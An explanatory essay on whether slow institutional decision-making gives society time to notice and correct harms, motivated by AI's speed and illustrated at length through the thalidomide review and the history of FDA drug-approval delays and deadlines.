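# Institutional decision speed and the time it gives society to correct harms

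## The claim that slow institutions give society time, and how to test it

Institutional decision speed is the pace at which companies, governments and other organisations make decisions and carry them out. A ministry drafts a rule, consults on it, has its lawyers review it and then hires people to apply it. A company budgets for a product, gets approval from committees and then manufactures it. Months or years pass between the first proposal and the first effect. Software can receive information and act on it in a fraction of a second.

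One argument about artificial intelligence is that the slowness of institutions, usually regarded as a fault, protects society in a way nobody planned. A company or a state acts through people, so it can act no faster than they can agree and carry out the work. The courts, journalists, regulators and rivals who might stop it also work at human speed. A harmful policy therefore spreads slowly enough for others to notice it, fight over it and end it before the damage becomes too large or too permanent to repair. Software that decides and acts faster than people can react would let harm spread faster than people could correct it. If that is right, handing decisions to AI removes a safeguard even when each decision is as good as the one a person would have made.

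### Where the argument comes from

The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) raised this worry before modern AI. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, he warned that people may be able to criticise a machine's work in theory but do so only long after the criticism has ceased to matter. In his business example, a bottle factory runs on a program for maximum output, and the owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener also saw that the power to stop a machine is not enough without information about when to use it. Similarly, a patient with ataxia may have sound muscles but cannot stand up without signals about the position of the limbs.

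The version about institutions grew out of a dispute over whether corporations already resemble superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. Boing Boing (2017), a web magazine, summarised a talk in which the novelist Charlie Stross called corporations "slow AIs", machines that pursue one kind of growth above every moral consideration. Those who reject the comparison emphasise that corporations are slow. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between speed, quality and collective superintelligence. A corporation comes closest to the collective kind because it can split a big job into many human-sized pieces, but it could not write an operating system in one minute, however many people it employed.

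Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment (the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend), argues that speed "does not parallelize". A thousand engineers can design a thousand parts at once, but decisions that depend on earlier decisions have to be made in order, each at the speed of a person. The article adds that the other corporations, governments, trading partners and opinionated public around a corporation also consist of people "running at equal speed". An advanced AI could think and act in quick succession, before people or corporations could react.

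This only partly supports the argument about institutions. Arbital's comparison is with a hypothetical AI whose goal is to turn everything into paperclips, which is very different from a program that sends out tax demands. The article also lists restraints other than equal speed. Managers personally face legal sanctions, employees may resist what the company wants, and the surrounding institutions are at least as intelligent as the company. So when society stopped a company from continuing to do harm, the company's slowness may have contributed little.

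### Speed as a problem for judgement and for law

Research on automated decisions applies the argument to credit scores and deleted posts. Susser (2022), in *Decision Time*, separates four aspects of their speed: how long a judgement takes, whether it comes before or after the conduct, how often it recurs, and how people experience it. A judgement can be wrong because it comes too soon. For example, a post that reads as a death threat may turn out, a few messages later, to be a joke between friends about a surprise party. Judgements can also come too often. Borrowers could once expect a new credit score about once a month, but credit bureaus now adjust scores constantly, which gives people less time to notice that they are heading the wrong way and change course.

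Susser's point most relevant to correction is that time saved at one stage of a decision can be lost at a later one. Social media companies automated the removal of posts, but the software made many mistakes. Users demanded a right to contest them, and the companies had to build slow and complicated appeals for people who had already suffered the mistake. Susser does not object to speed as such, and notes that Americans want criminal trials to be speedy and legislation to be slow. But slowness can be a privilege, as when Facebook gave politicians and celebrities a more deliberate review than ordinary users before it removed their posts.

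Law has also relied on slowness as an unwritten assumption. *Move Fast and Break Things* (Chesterman, 2020) gives the example of divorce records. They were nominally public, but an acquaintance or employer was unlikely to find them while the only copy was on paper in a government office. Lawyers call this practical obscurity, and it disappeared once the records became searchable online. Price-fixing is a harder case because competition law focused on a meeting of minds between firms, whereas pricing software can adjust so quickly that prices move together without any agreement.

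Chesterman considers many of these problems more practical than conceptual, and doubts that delay will solve them all. Stock exchanges impose delay through circuit breakers, rules that automatically halt trading when prices move too far too fast. In a shorter account of the same work, Chesterman accepts that slowing everything down may be the only way to keep using regulatory tools built for a human timescale. But he calls slowing down unsustainable, and expects new rules and institutions, with AI systems doing some of the investigating and enforcement.

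### The terms and a simple model

"Fast" can describe a decision, a harm or a correction, and people arguing about speed often switch between these meanings. The table gives each interval a term and applies the terms to an invented example, an office that adopts a faulty billing rule.

| Term | Meaning | Invented billing office |
|---|---|---|
| Decision time | Time an organisation takes from considering an action to carrying it out | 180 days to adopt the rule |
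| Harm rate | Harm the action does per day (or per second) while it continues | 100 wrong bills a day |
| Latency of harm | Delay between exposure to something harmful and the harm becoming visible | 30 days until a customer sees the error |
| Detection time | Time from the start of the harmful action until someone able to raise the alarm recognises the harm | 240 days |
| Response time | Time from recognising the harm until the action behind it stops | 60 days |
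| Correction time | Detection time plus response time | 300 days |
| Correction window | Time available before the harm can no longer be prevented or undone | 730 days, when the office destroys the records it needs for refunds |

*Machine speed* means decisions that software makes and carries out faster than a person could review each one.

Two lines of arithmetic connect the terms:

harm before correction = harm rate × correction time

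correction succeeds only if correction time < correction window

The hypothetical office sends 100 wrong bills a day for 300 days before the error is corrected, or 30,000 in total. If software replaces the office and sends 5,000 wrong bills a day, the error must be corrected within 30,000 ÷ 5,000 = 6 days to keep the total at or below 30,000. If correction still takes 300 days, the software sends 1.5 million wrong bills.

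Detection might quicken on its own, since more wrong bills bring more complaints, but this does little good if the response stays slow. If the problem is detected once 24,000 wrong bills are out, as it was at the office after 240 days, the software reaches that point in under five days. But if stopping it still takes 60 days of meetings, another 300,000 wrong bills follow, and the total comes to 324,000, nearly eleven times the office's. Even that is too low, because customers cannot see an error, and so cannot complain, in the first 30 days, and by then the software has sent 150,000 wrong bills.

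The formula does not include decision time, so it does not directly support the claim that slow decisions protect people, though they can do so indirectly. A long deliberation gives critics a chance to object before anything happens. Slowness also keeps the harm rate down where every harmful act needs its own slow decision, as when a clerk writes each bill by hand. But a company can spend two years approving a product and then sell it to a million people in a week. Stopping is also a decision, so an organisation that is slow to start a harmful action may be just as slow to end it. An organisation that takes years over harmful actions also takes years over useful ones, and the formula does not count the benefits lost to that delay.

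The model assumes a constant harm rate. Where harm feeds on itself, as when a rumour spreads, a later day does more harm than an earlier one. The model also treats the amount of harm and the chance of undoing it as separate, and the two can vary independently. The office could refund 1.5 million bills, at great expense, if it acted within two years. A single irreversible act leaves no time for correction afterwards, however small the harm rate. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) defines control over AI as requiring that identifiable people can detect a serious problem and intervene while that can still change the outcome. For an irreversible decision, those people have to act beforehand.

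### A century of change in ten years

The broadest version of the argument concerns the pace of history. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) ask the reader to imagine every discovery and invention from 1925 to 2025 arriving in the decade after 1925. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific would happen in late 1925 and the first Moon landing in mid-1929. The first atomic bomb test would come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Second World War would last about seven months, and the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours.

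MacAskill and Moorhouse then point out that if every process in history ran ten times faster, including people's thinking and parliamentary timetables, the same events would happen in the same order with the same results. Acceleration matters when it is uneven. Technology can speed up while human thought, learning and conversation stay as they are, and many institutions keep to rigid schedules. Their second version of the thought experiment therefore leaves technology at its historical pace but has everyone awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day, about a tenth of a normal waking day. People would have less time to understand each development and would be under more pressure to act on it.

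The billing arithmetic gives the same result. If everything speeds up tenfold, the harm rate rises by a factor of ten and the correction time falls to a tenth, so the total damage, which is their product, stays the same. The correction window shrinks in proportion to the correction time, so a correction that would have come in time still does. If only the harmful action speeds up tenfold, the damage grows tenfold, whereas if only the correction does, the damage falls to a tenth.

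MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to bring about such a decade, though not at an equal pace in every field, and they do not claim that it would be worse than slower progress. They write about the rate of invention, while Susser and Chesterman write about how quickly a system processes a case or a trade. That speed can rise a thousandfold in a year without any new inventions. The comparison between harm and correction applies to both, but evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the other.

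### Two objections

If speeding up every institution equally changes nothing, slowing them all down equally changes nothing either. This is a problem for the claim that slow institutions give society time, because the institutions that correct harms are slow too. A court that takes four years to hear a case gives little protection against a company that can cause the harm in two. Major laws took years to draft, negotiate and put into effect long before AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by an international group of experts, contrasts that pace with AI capabilities that improve from month to month.

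A regulator can fail to prevent harm even when no machine is involved. FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, had voiced concerns about the bank Credit Suisse for years, as Rosenbacke and colleagues recount. It had broad powers and used many of them, but never the strongest, and in 2023 the bank collapsed over a weekend. Slowness helps only where it delays the harmful action more than it delays the people trying to stop it, which is not guaranteed.

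The other objection runs the opposite way, and denies that being slower than a machine means losing control of it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, put this formally. They write $\tau_{\text{AI}}$ for the typical interval between important changes in the AI systems people deploy, and $\tau_{\text{response}}$ for the time needed to assess a change and put an adequate response in place. The worrying condition is

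$$\tau_{\text{AI}} < \tau_{\text{response}}$$

This inequality does not show that safeguards fail. Existing restrictions may already cover the new behaviour, the developer may hold the system back until the response is ready, or the frequent changes may be small. The inequality also does not show that the gap between capability and control is widening. Safeguards may have enough margin to absorb a widening gap, and a gap that never widens may have been unsafe from the start.

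In the billing example, a rule that sends every unusual bill to a clerk before it goes out could bring the harm rate close to zero, however fast the program runs. Nobody would need to keep pace with the program, because the limit would already be in place. Rosenbacke and colleagues are similarly careful about their own proposal that AI companies publish how long each new system took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. They treat a gap between the two times as a warning sign and see no reason in principle why checking must take less time than building.

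I think this objection defeats the strong form of the claim, on which machine speed by itself means loss of control.

A weaker form of the claim still holds. The case for slow institutions rests on harms that nobody foresaw, since limits set in advance work against the others. People still have to notice unforeseen harms and act on them, so the time they need to do this matters.

### The questions for each case

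History can test this weaker claim, with some care. It is not enough that an institution was slow and that the harm eventually ended. The slowness must have held the harm back, or given someone an opening to prevent it, that a quicker decision would have closed. Known cases also lean one way: a harm enters the record because someone noticed it in the end, so the longest detection times are missing. With those cautions, the same five questions apply to a drug review in 1960 and to an AI agent in 2026:

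1. How long did the organisation take from considering the action to carrying it out?
2. How much harm did the action do per day, or per second, once it had begun?
3. How long did it take for someone able to raise the alarm to recognise the harm, and how much of that time was latency that no amount of attention could have shortened?
4. How long after that did the action stop, and who or what held it up?
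5. What could people still undo by then, and what had become permanent?

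## Thalidomide: how a slow review kept a drug off the American market

The American review of thalidomide is probably the best-known case in which a slow decision prevented a disaster. The West German company Chemie Grünenthal launched the drug in November 1957 and marketed it as a sedative without the dangers of older sleeping pills. *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* (Vargesson, 2015) reports that companies distributed it in 46 countries, often for morning sickness, and that it caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children. The drug never went on sale in the United States, where Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist, reviewed it for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a medicine may be sold.

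### Fourteen months of objections

On 12 September 1960, six weeks after Kelsey joined the FDA, the American company Merrell applied to sell thalidomide. Kelsey recalled in *Autobiographical Reflections* that her supervisors gave her the application because she was new and they expected a sleeping pill to be easy to review.

The law gave the FDA 60 days to object to a new drug. If it sent no objection, whether because the reviewers had none or because they forgot, the drug was approved automatically and the company could start selling it. The agency was worried enough about this to remind reviewers on the 59th day, and Kelsey had heard of one drug that was approved because somebody missed the deadline.

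All three people who reviewed the application found faults. The chemist, Lee Geismar, had unanswered questions about the chemistry. Because she read German, she also noticed that Merrell had mistranslated some of the original research. The pharmacologist, Jiro Oyama, thought the animal results looked good but asked how much of the drug the animals had absorbed, since a drug that hardly enters the blood can seem harmless at any dose. Kelsey assessed the human studies, which consisted of about thirty doctors' reports, most of them closer to testimonials than to science.

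On 10 November, the 59th day, Kelsey wrote to Merrell that the application was incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period. According to the Scientific American podcast episode *Was Thalidomide Safe?*, she had learned of this option from Barbara Moulton, a friend who had testified to the Senate about the FDA's failings. Merrell sent more material, the reviewers found more gaps, and the process began again. Merrell had hoped to be selling the drug by Christmas, the best season for sedatives. In January 1961, Joseph Murray, who handled the application for the company, complained to Kelsey's superiors.

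Kelsey had no evidence that thalidomide harmed anyone until she read a letter from Leslie Florence, a Scottish doctor, in the *British Medical Journal* of 31 December 1960. It described four patients who had numbness or burning in their feet and hands, cramps and poor muscle control after taking the drug for more than a year. A postal strike delayed the issue, so it did not reach her until late January or early February. Distillers, the British distributor, had put a warning about nerve damage on its labels by September 1960, the month Merrell applied. Murray phoned Kelsey several times that February without mentioning the problem, and did not admit that he had seen Florence's letter until she asked him. On 25 May she wrote to him that Merrell had apparently known of the nerve damage and had not forthrightly disclosed it.

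The nerve damage led Kelsey to ask about pregnancy. Doctors had recently learned that newborns cannot break down some drugs as adults do, and that hormones given to prevent miscarriage had masculinised some baby girls. If a few months of thalidomide could injure an adult's nerves, she wanted to know what nine months might do to a fetus. Merrell had studied the drug's use only in late pregnancy and would not run a further study, though it offered to print a warning against taking the drug in pregnancy. Kelsey did not foresee missing limbs. She recalled that her objections were largely theoretical and rested on the absence of evidence that the drug was safe.

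On 30 November 1961 Murray phoned to say that Grünenthal was taking thalidomide off the German market because it might cause birth defects. Merrell withdrew its American application on 8 March 1962.

### Four years on sale in Germany

The first child known to have been harmed was born without ears on Christmas Day 1956, eleven months before the launch. Her father, a Grünenthal employee, had taken samples home to his pregnant wife. *The History of Thalidomide* (Botting, first published in 2002) traces the reports that followed. In 1959 a Munich gynaecologist described a baby with phocomelia, in which hands or feet grow almost directly from the shoulders or hips, and could find no earlier case in the German literature. In September 1960, the month of Merrell's application, two doctors told a paediatric meeting about two severely malformed children born on consecutive days in one small town.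 A year later a clinic in Krefeld reported 13 limb deformities in ten months, compared with four in all of the 1950s.

Part of the delay in recognising the cause was unavoidable. Thalidomide causes these malformations when a woman takes it between about day 20 and day 36 after fertilisation, and Vargesson cites reports that one tablet in that period can be enough. Birth comes about 266 days after fertilisation, so the injury stayed hidden for nearly eight months. Time reported in *Thalidomide on Trial* that the paediatrician Widukind Lenz showed the court trying Grünenthal's staff a graph in which the rise in malformations followed the rise in sales by eight months. By the time doctors saw one injured baby, other women had been taking the drug for another eight months. Stopping sales could not help women whose embryos the drug had already damaged, so affected births continued into the summer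 of 1962.

But eight months is only a sixth of the four years between launch and withdrawal. Phocomelia occurs naturally, though very rarely, so a single case looked like bad luck, and nobody was comparing births across the country. Mothers did not always remember taking a sleeping pill. When Lenz asked one family about drugs taken in pregnancy, he received a list of ten that did not include thalidomide.

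A false belief about thalidomide's use in America further delayed recognition of its harm. In August 1961 the paediatrician H. Weicker found thalidomide in five of 20 case histories, but he dismissed the link because he had been told that Americans used the drug widely and had no epidemic of birth defects. Kelsey noted that a letter from the German manufacturer gave this impression. Murray was meanwhile telling the FDA that any problem in pregnancy would already have shown up in Europe, so he too was treating a lack of reports from across the Atlantic as evidence of safety.

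In Australia, the obstetrician William McBride detected the harm more quickly. He delivered three malformed babies between 4 May and 8 June 1961, found that all three mothers had taken thalidomide, and persuaded his hospital to stop using it on 13 June. He also told Distillers' Australian representatives, but his report did not reach the company in London until 21 November. By then Lenz had reached the same conclusion and had written to Grünenthal on 16 November. The two warnings ended sales in West Germany and in Britain, where doctors had prescribed the drug since 1958. About 5,000 of the injured children were West German, according to *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany*.

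### Where the delay came from, and why it helped

American law did not require this delay. If Kelsey and her colleagues had done nothing, Merrell could have started selling the drug in November 1960, a year before the German withdrawal. *Die Thalidomid-Embryopathie* (Lenz and Knapp, 1962) put the share of affected newborns in Hamburg at 0.17%. The United States had roughly four million births a year, so the same rate would have meant about 6,800 injured children a year. That is probably too high for a drug's first year on sale, but it gives an idea of the scale.

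The reviewers could extend the review only by finding real faults. They were expected to list all their objections at once, and Kelsey wrote that holding one back until the next deadline was "not sporting". A better application might therefore have succeeded within the first 60 days. Kelsey suspected that Merrell had put little effort into its application because the drug's success in Europe made approval look certain.

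The American delay worked partly because other countries had not waited. Merrell never studied whether thalidomide was safe in pregnancy, so the fourteen months of waiting produced no evidence on that question in the United States. The evidence came from women in Germany, Britain and Australia who were already taking the drug. If every country had been as slow as the United States, Lenz and McBride would have had far fewer injured children to learn from, and someone would have had to find the danger in animals or in a trial.

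Canada's experience shows how much it mattered that thalidomide was not yet on sale in the United States. Merrell was already selling the drug in Canada when the German news arrived, and continued until March 1962, three months after the German and British withdrawals, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Thalidomide in Canada*. It stopped because the Canadian authorities asked it to. In the United States, the FDA did not have to act on the news to keep the drug out of pharmacies. Kelsey knew that removing an approved drug was tedious, and gave this as a reason for settling every problem before approval.

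### The pills already in doctors' offices

The refusal to approve thalidomide kept it out of pharmacies, but Merrell had been giving it to doctors for what it called clinical trials, which didn't require the FDA's permission. *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* reports that Merrell sent more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors, who gave them to about 20,000 patients. At least 207 of those patients were pregnant.

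Much of this was marketing. Merrell's sales staff had instructions to tell doctors that approval was close, and some doctors heard that they didn't need to worry much about keeping records. The FDA knew of only the thirty or forty doctors named in the application. It had asked Merrell to question its investigators about nerve damage, but the request covered only doctors whose patients had taken the drug for several months, which gave the company an excuse to leave out the rest.

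Merrell began warning doctors on 5 December 1961, but it wrote to only 37 in the United States, about 3% of those who had the drug, according to Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?*. Kelsey and her colleagues assumed the warning had reached every doctor who had the drug. They began to doubt this in March, when Merrell mentioned a later letter to all the doctors it had supplied. On 6 April 1962, Helen Taussig, a heart specialist who had spent six weeks investigating in Germany, showed Kelsey photographs and case histories that left little doubt that thalidomide caused the birth defects. The FDA asked for the full list of doctors five days later.

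| Interval in the American case | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Time the law allowed for an objection | from 12 September 1960 | 60 |
| From application to news of the German withdrawal | to 30 November 1961 | 444 |
| From that news to the FDA's request for the full list of doctors | to 11 April 1962 | 132 |
| From that news to the front-page story that alerted the public | to 15 July 1962 | 227 |
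| From that news to Merrell's report that its recall was complete | to 20 July 1962 | 232 |

The government issued no public warning before the *Washington Post* story appeared. *Time* had named the drug's American brand in February and the *New York Times* had reported Taussig's findings on page 37 in April, but few people seem to have noticed. Sherri Chessen, a television presenter in Arizona, became pregnant in early May 1962, more than five months after the FDA heard the German news. She took thalidomide that her husband had brought back from London, and learned what it was only after reading about the danger in July. A public warning in the spring might have reached her, though a recall of Merrell's tablets would not have covered her supply.

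Kelsey gave several reasons for the slow response. Any report of a side effect is at first met with doubt about whether the drug caused it, little had been published before February 1962, and the FDA believed that Merrell had the drug under control. Visiting more than a thousand doctors also took time. The FDA eventually linked ten children with phocomelia to Merrell's tablets and at least seven more to thalidomide obtained abroad. Kelsey did not think the count was complete, because doctors had handed out samples casually and nobody could count the miscarriages. Congress responded with the 1962 drug amendments, which among other things required companies to tell the FDA about trials before starting them.

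### Design or luck

Taussig believed that the American system would have approved thalidomide. Her view is plausible, because by late 1961 Merrell had offered to put warnings about nerve damage and pregnancy on the label, and the FDA had accepted such disclaimers for other drugs. If the German discovery had come a year later, Merrell might well have satisfied the reviewers first. A label would have prevented some injuries but probably not most, because the dangerous period begins about 34 days after a woman's last period, when many women do not yet know that they are pregnant.

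The timing of the discovery depended partly on chance. Karl Schulte-Hillen, a law student, had a son with shortened arms six weeks after his sister had a baby with similar injuries. His search for an expert who would listen led Lenz to investigate. Chance also delayed the discovery. Weicker might have identified the drug in August if he had not been misinformed about America, and McBride's warning took five months to reach London.

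It was also lucky that the application went to Kelsey, who had studied quinine's effects on embryos and did not give way to pressure. The historian Cheryl Warsh told Scientific American that Murray was used to long lunches with FDA staff and easy approvals. In UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*, the FDA historian John Swann calls the episode the agency's "most impactful near-miss".

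Expertise and the law mattered as well as luck. Warsh (2018) describes Kelsey as part of a "new wave" of highly educated specialists in government, and her two colleagues found faults independently. Most importantly, American law required a company to submit evidence of safety before selling a drug. Britain had no such requirement, and West Germany had no effective drug law. The American requirement gave Kelsey a rule to enforce, though it did not guarantee her enough time.

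It is harder to judge whether animal tests would have caught the danger without the European cases. Laboratories usually used mice, which are less sensitive to thalidomide than rabbits or monkeys. In rats the drug more often kills the embryo than deforms it, and some early experiments found no effect because the drug had broken down in solution. Botting, who writes against opponents of animal testing, is confident that the tests Britain recommended in the early 1960s would have exposed the danger. Those tests required pregnant rabbits as well as mice or rats. But experts wrote the recommendations because of thalidomide, so they are weak evidence of what a company would have done in 1960.

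Botting's better argument is based on the tests of meprobamate, a sedative described in 1954. Its developers mated rats that had been taking the drug and examined the newborns, so testing for effects on offspring was possible before thalidomide went on sale. Grünenthal did not give thalidomide to pregnant animals before people took it. George Somers, the chief pharmacologist at Distillers, gave it to pregnant rabbits after the withdrawal and published evidence of deformed limbs within about five months. If Merrell had run the same experiment when Kelsey first asked about pregnancy in the spring of 1961, it could have had the result before Lenz wrote to Grünenthal.

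## What slow drug approval costs, and what happens when it is speeded up

A review that keeps harmful medicines off the market also delays useful ones. After thalidomide, Congress made the American review much more demanding, and doctors and economists have argued ever since about whether the extra time prevents more deaths than it causes. Later laws made the review faster again, so there is evidence about the effects of both slowing it down and speeding it up.

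Before 1962 a company had to show only that its drug was safe. The 1962 amendments also required "substantial evidence" that it worked. In practice this meant controlled trials, which compare patients who take the drug with similar patients who do not. Companies had to send the FDA their plans and animal results before testing a drug on people, and the agency could stop a trial it considered unsafe. Congress also abolished the automatic approval that could have let thalidomide through.

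Reviews became much longer than the 60 days Kelsey had started with. By 1991 the average approval took 24.2 months, according to *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts* by Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues. A *Wall Street Journal* count, cited in KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, puts the 1991 average at 33 months. Neither figure includes the years of trials before the application.

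### The drug lag

In 1973 William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, compared the new drugs that reached Britain and the United States between 1962 and 1971. Of the drugs available in both countries by 1971, about twice as many had gone on sale first in Britain as in the United States. Of those available in only one country, nearly four times as many were in Britain. Critics of the FDA called this delay the drug lag.

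A count of drugs is a poor measure of the effect on patients, because the fifth version of a sedative counts as much as the first treatment for a fatal disease. So in a 1975 book, Wardell and his colleague Louis Lasagna looked in each field of medicine for drugs that British doctors could prescribe and American doctors could not. Beta blockers, which slow the heart and lower blood pressure, were one of the most serious gaps. Wardell estimated that one of them, practolol, could save about 10,000 American lives a year.

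Practolol, a beta blocker, is evidence for both sides of the debate over slow drug approval. It damaged some British patients' eyes and scarred the lining of the abdomen in others, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. American patients avoided those injuries because they never had the drug. But they also had to wait for other beta blockers that save lives after a heart attack.

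In 1985, the policy analyst Dale Gieringer published the best-known estimate of total deaths from delayed drug approval. He estimated that American delay led to 21,000 to 120,000 deaths per decade, while the FDA's greater caution saved 5,000 to 10,000 lives. Estimates of this kind multiply the lives a drug could save each year by the number of years it was late. That probably overstates the loss, since doctors take time to adopt a new drug even when they are free to prescribe it. The yearly figure also tends to come from evidence that did not exist during the delay. The large trials that settled whether beta blockers prevent deaths after a heart attack appeared in 1981 and 1982, so a regulator in 1972 could not have known the yearly figure that critics later used.

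### What Peltzman counted

In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman tried to weigh the good drugs that Americans had lost against the useless ones they had been spared. *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021) describes his method.

Peltzman first counted new chemical entities, meaning drugs with an active ingredient that nobody had sold before. From trends in the drug market, he estimated that the United States would have gained about 41 a year without the amendments, much as it had in the 1950s, but it gained about 16.

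The amendments were meant to keep out drugs that did not work, and losing 25 drugs a year does no harm if those 25 were ineffective. Peltzman reasoned that patients and doctors would stop buying a useless drug after some experience with it. If the amendments had kept out many such drugs, new drugs introduced after 1962 should have held their sales better than earlier ones, but they did not. He also looked at drugs that the American Medical Association rated ineffective. These had been more common before 1963 and did lose market share after their launch, but they made up a slightly larger percentage of drug sales after the amendments than before.

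He concluded that consumers had lost much more by going without good drugs than the little they had gained by avoiding bad ones. The net loss was about as large as a 5 to 10% tax on every prescription.

Much depends on whether doctors and patients can learn from experience that a drug is useless. A patient with a cold or back pain usually recovers whatever the doctor prescribes, and both may credit the drug. A drug may therefore keep selling even if it doesn't work. The FDA later re-examined the drugs it had approved between 1938 and 1962 on safety alone, with help from the National Academy of Sciences. By 1984 it had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective, about three in ten. Many of these products may have sold poorly, so the count does not refute an estimate based on spending, but it does show that many useless medicines stayed on sale for decades despite doctors' experience with them.

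Another reply is that new drugs became scarcer in other countries too. Chemists may have used up the easier discoveries, and thalidomide made companies more careful everywhere. In 1978, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain during the 1960s. If the British decline would have happened in America anyway, that leaves a twofold fall to attribute to American regulation, which is large but much less than sixfold. In a similar comparison, Peltzman found that American introductions fell 54% relative to British ones.

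Britain is an imperfect comparison. It set up its own drug safety committee after thalidomide, so comparing the two countries would make the American law look less harmful than it was. American companies also developed drugs for both markets, so a law that discouraged their research would have reduced the supply in Britain too. The drug lag was probably real, and the amendments probably caused much of it, but nobody has a reliable figure for the deaths.

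### Why the victims of delay are hard to see

Reviewers face public blame for approving a bad drug but very little for delaying a good one, because the victims of delay are hard to identify. The public could see the children whom thalidomide injured and knew what had injured them. When a man died of a heart attack in 1975 for want of a beta blocker, his family did not know that a drug might have saved him. No doctor could have proved that it would have, because the drug would have saved only some of the people who took it.

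Delay in approving drugs is a harm with an extremely long detection time, because people can usually find it only by comparing countries or through statistical analysis years later. The usual defence of slow institutions, that they give society time to notice a harm, does not help when the slowness itself causes a harm that society cannot see.

People with AIDS knew their diagnosis, knew which drugs were in trials, and could count the friends who died waiting. Their protests in the late 1980s helped to win faster access to experimental drugs. Some activists later regretted this. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) quotes an AIDS advocate who said that activists and regulators had released toxic drugs without rigorous evidence that they worked.

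The victims of a bad approval can be just as hard to identify. Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx from 1999 until 2004, then withdrew it because it raised the risk of heart attacks. Heart attacks are common in the older people who took it, so no single case looked suspicious, whereas thalidomide's harm stood out because the malformations were so rare.

### Waiting for evidence and waiting in a queue

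Drug approval can be slow because testing takes time or because the agency is short of reviewers. Following patients for a year to see whether they develop heart trouble produces new knowledge that can protect people. Leaving an application unread for a year can protect people only if other countries happen to learn of the drug's harms in the meantime, as they did with thalidomide.

Delays in approving generic drugs, which are copies of drugs whose patents have expired, consist largely of waiting for the FDA. The agency has already accepted that the original works, and patients have taken it for years. A maker of a generic needs approval but does not have to repeat the trials. A 1984 law required the FDA to decide these applications within 180 days but set no penalty for missing the deadline. By 2015, Mulligan reports, thousands of applications were pending and the median approval took 42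 months. Companies spent some of that time correcting faulty applications, but much of it was waiting.

The queue cost money because generics are cheap only when they compete with each other. A single generic was priced about 6% below the branded drug. With two generics on the market, the price was 48% below, and with three it was 56% below. About a quarter of the markets that had any generic had only one.

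In 2012 Congress let the FDA charge generic manufacturers fees to pay for reviewers, but by 2015 the median approval time had risen from 32 months to 42, and approvals had not increased. After 2017 a new commissioner, Scott Gottlieb, and a new law gave priority to drugs with few competitors. Average monthly approvals rose from 54 in the previous two years to 73, then fell to 61 in the two years after he left. Mulligan calculates that easier entry for generics somewhat discourages the invention of new drugs, because the inventor's profits end sooner, but that consumers gain more from lower prices than they lose from having fewer new drugs.

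Peltzman had to show that the missing drugs would have worked, which his critics could always doubt. Mulligan's result updates his argument with generics, for which nobody needs to settle that question. But the result is narrower, because it does not address how much evidence to demand for a drug that nobody has taken before.

In Mulligan's other case, Covid vaccines, the two kinds of time are easy to tell apart. Pfizer and BioNTech began their large trial in late July 2020, with about 44,000 volunteers. The FDA wanted at least half of them followed for two months after their last dose, since most serious reactions to vaccines appear within that time. The companies applied on 20 November and the FDA authorised the vaccine on 11 December. Governments had ordered doses before anyone knew the result, so manufacturing did not have to wait for the trial. Most of the time saved came from running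 stages at the same time and reviewing the application ahead of others, while the agency kept the two months of follow-up.

Mulligan describes the net benefits of this speed as unprecedented, because the vaccines helped the whole economy to recover as well as saving lives. He also counts a harm of delay that earlier studies left out. People waiting for an approved treatment turn to remedies outside the FDA's control that may be useless or dangerous. Roughly 40,000 Americans died of Covid that winter in the three weeks between the application and the authorisation. An earlier decision would have prevented only a small part of those deaths, since doses were scarce and immunity takes weeks to develop.

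### The deadlines of 1992

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 addressed the backlog of drugs awaiting approval. Companies agreed to pay fees to the FDA, which agreed in return to decide nine out of ten applications by a deadline. The deadline was six months for "priority" drugs, which promised a significant improvement on existing treatments, and twelve months for the rest. Congress shortened the twelve-month deadline to ten months in 1997. If the FDA missed the target, it risked losing the fees that paid its reviewers.

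Berndt and colleagues found that the average approval time fell from 24.2 months in 1991 to 14.2 in 2002, and attributed about two-thirds of the fall to the law. The fees paid for more reviewers, who could shorten the queue without reading less carefully, but a deadline can also end a review before the reviewers have finished.

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and his colleagues looked for signs of this, first checking whether deadlines changed the timing of decisions. They used all 1,034 new chemical drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of a review, they estimated the chance that a drug still waiting would be approved that month, allowing for the size of the FDA's staff and the company that applied. Under the six-month deadline, that chance was eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, and by the eighth month it had dropped to about a twelfth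 of its peak. There was no such peak before the law. Approvals of ordinary drugs bunched in the twelfth month, and when Congress moved their deadline to ten months, a new peak appeared in the tenth.

In the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008, Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported that 14% of the drugs approved near a deadline later had a severe safety problem, compared with 3% of other drugs. They counted a problem as severe if the drug was withdrawn or received a new black-box warning, the most serious warning the FDA puts on a label.

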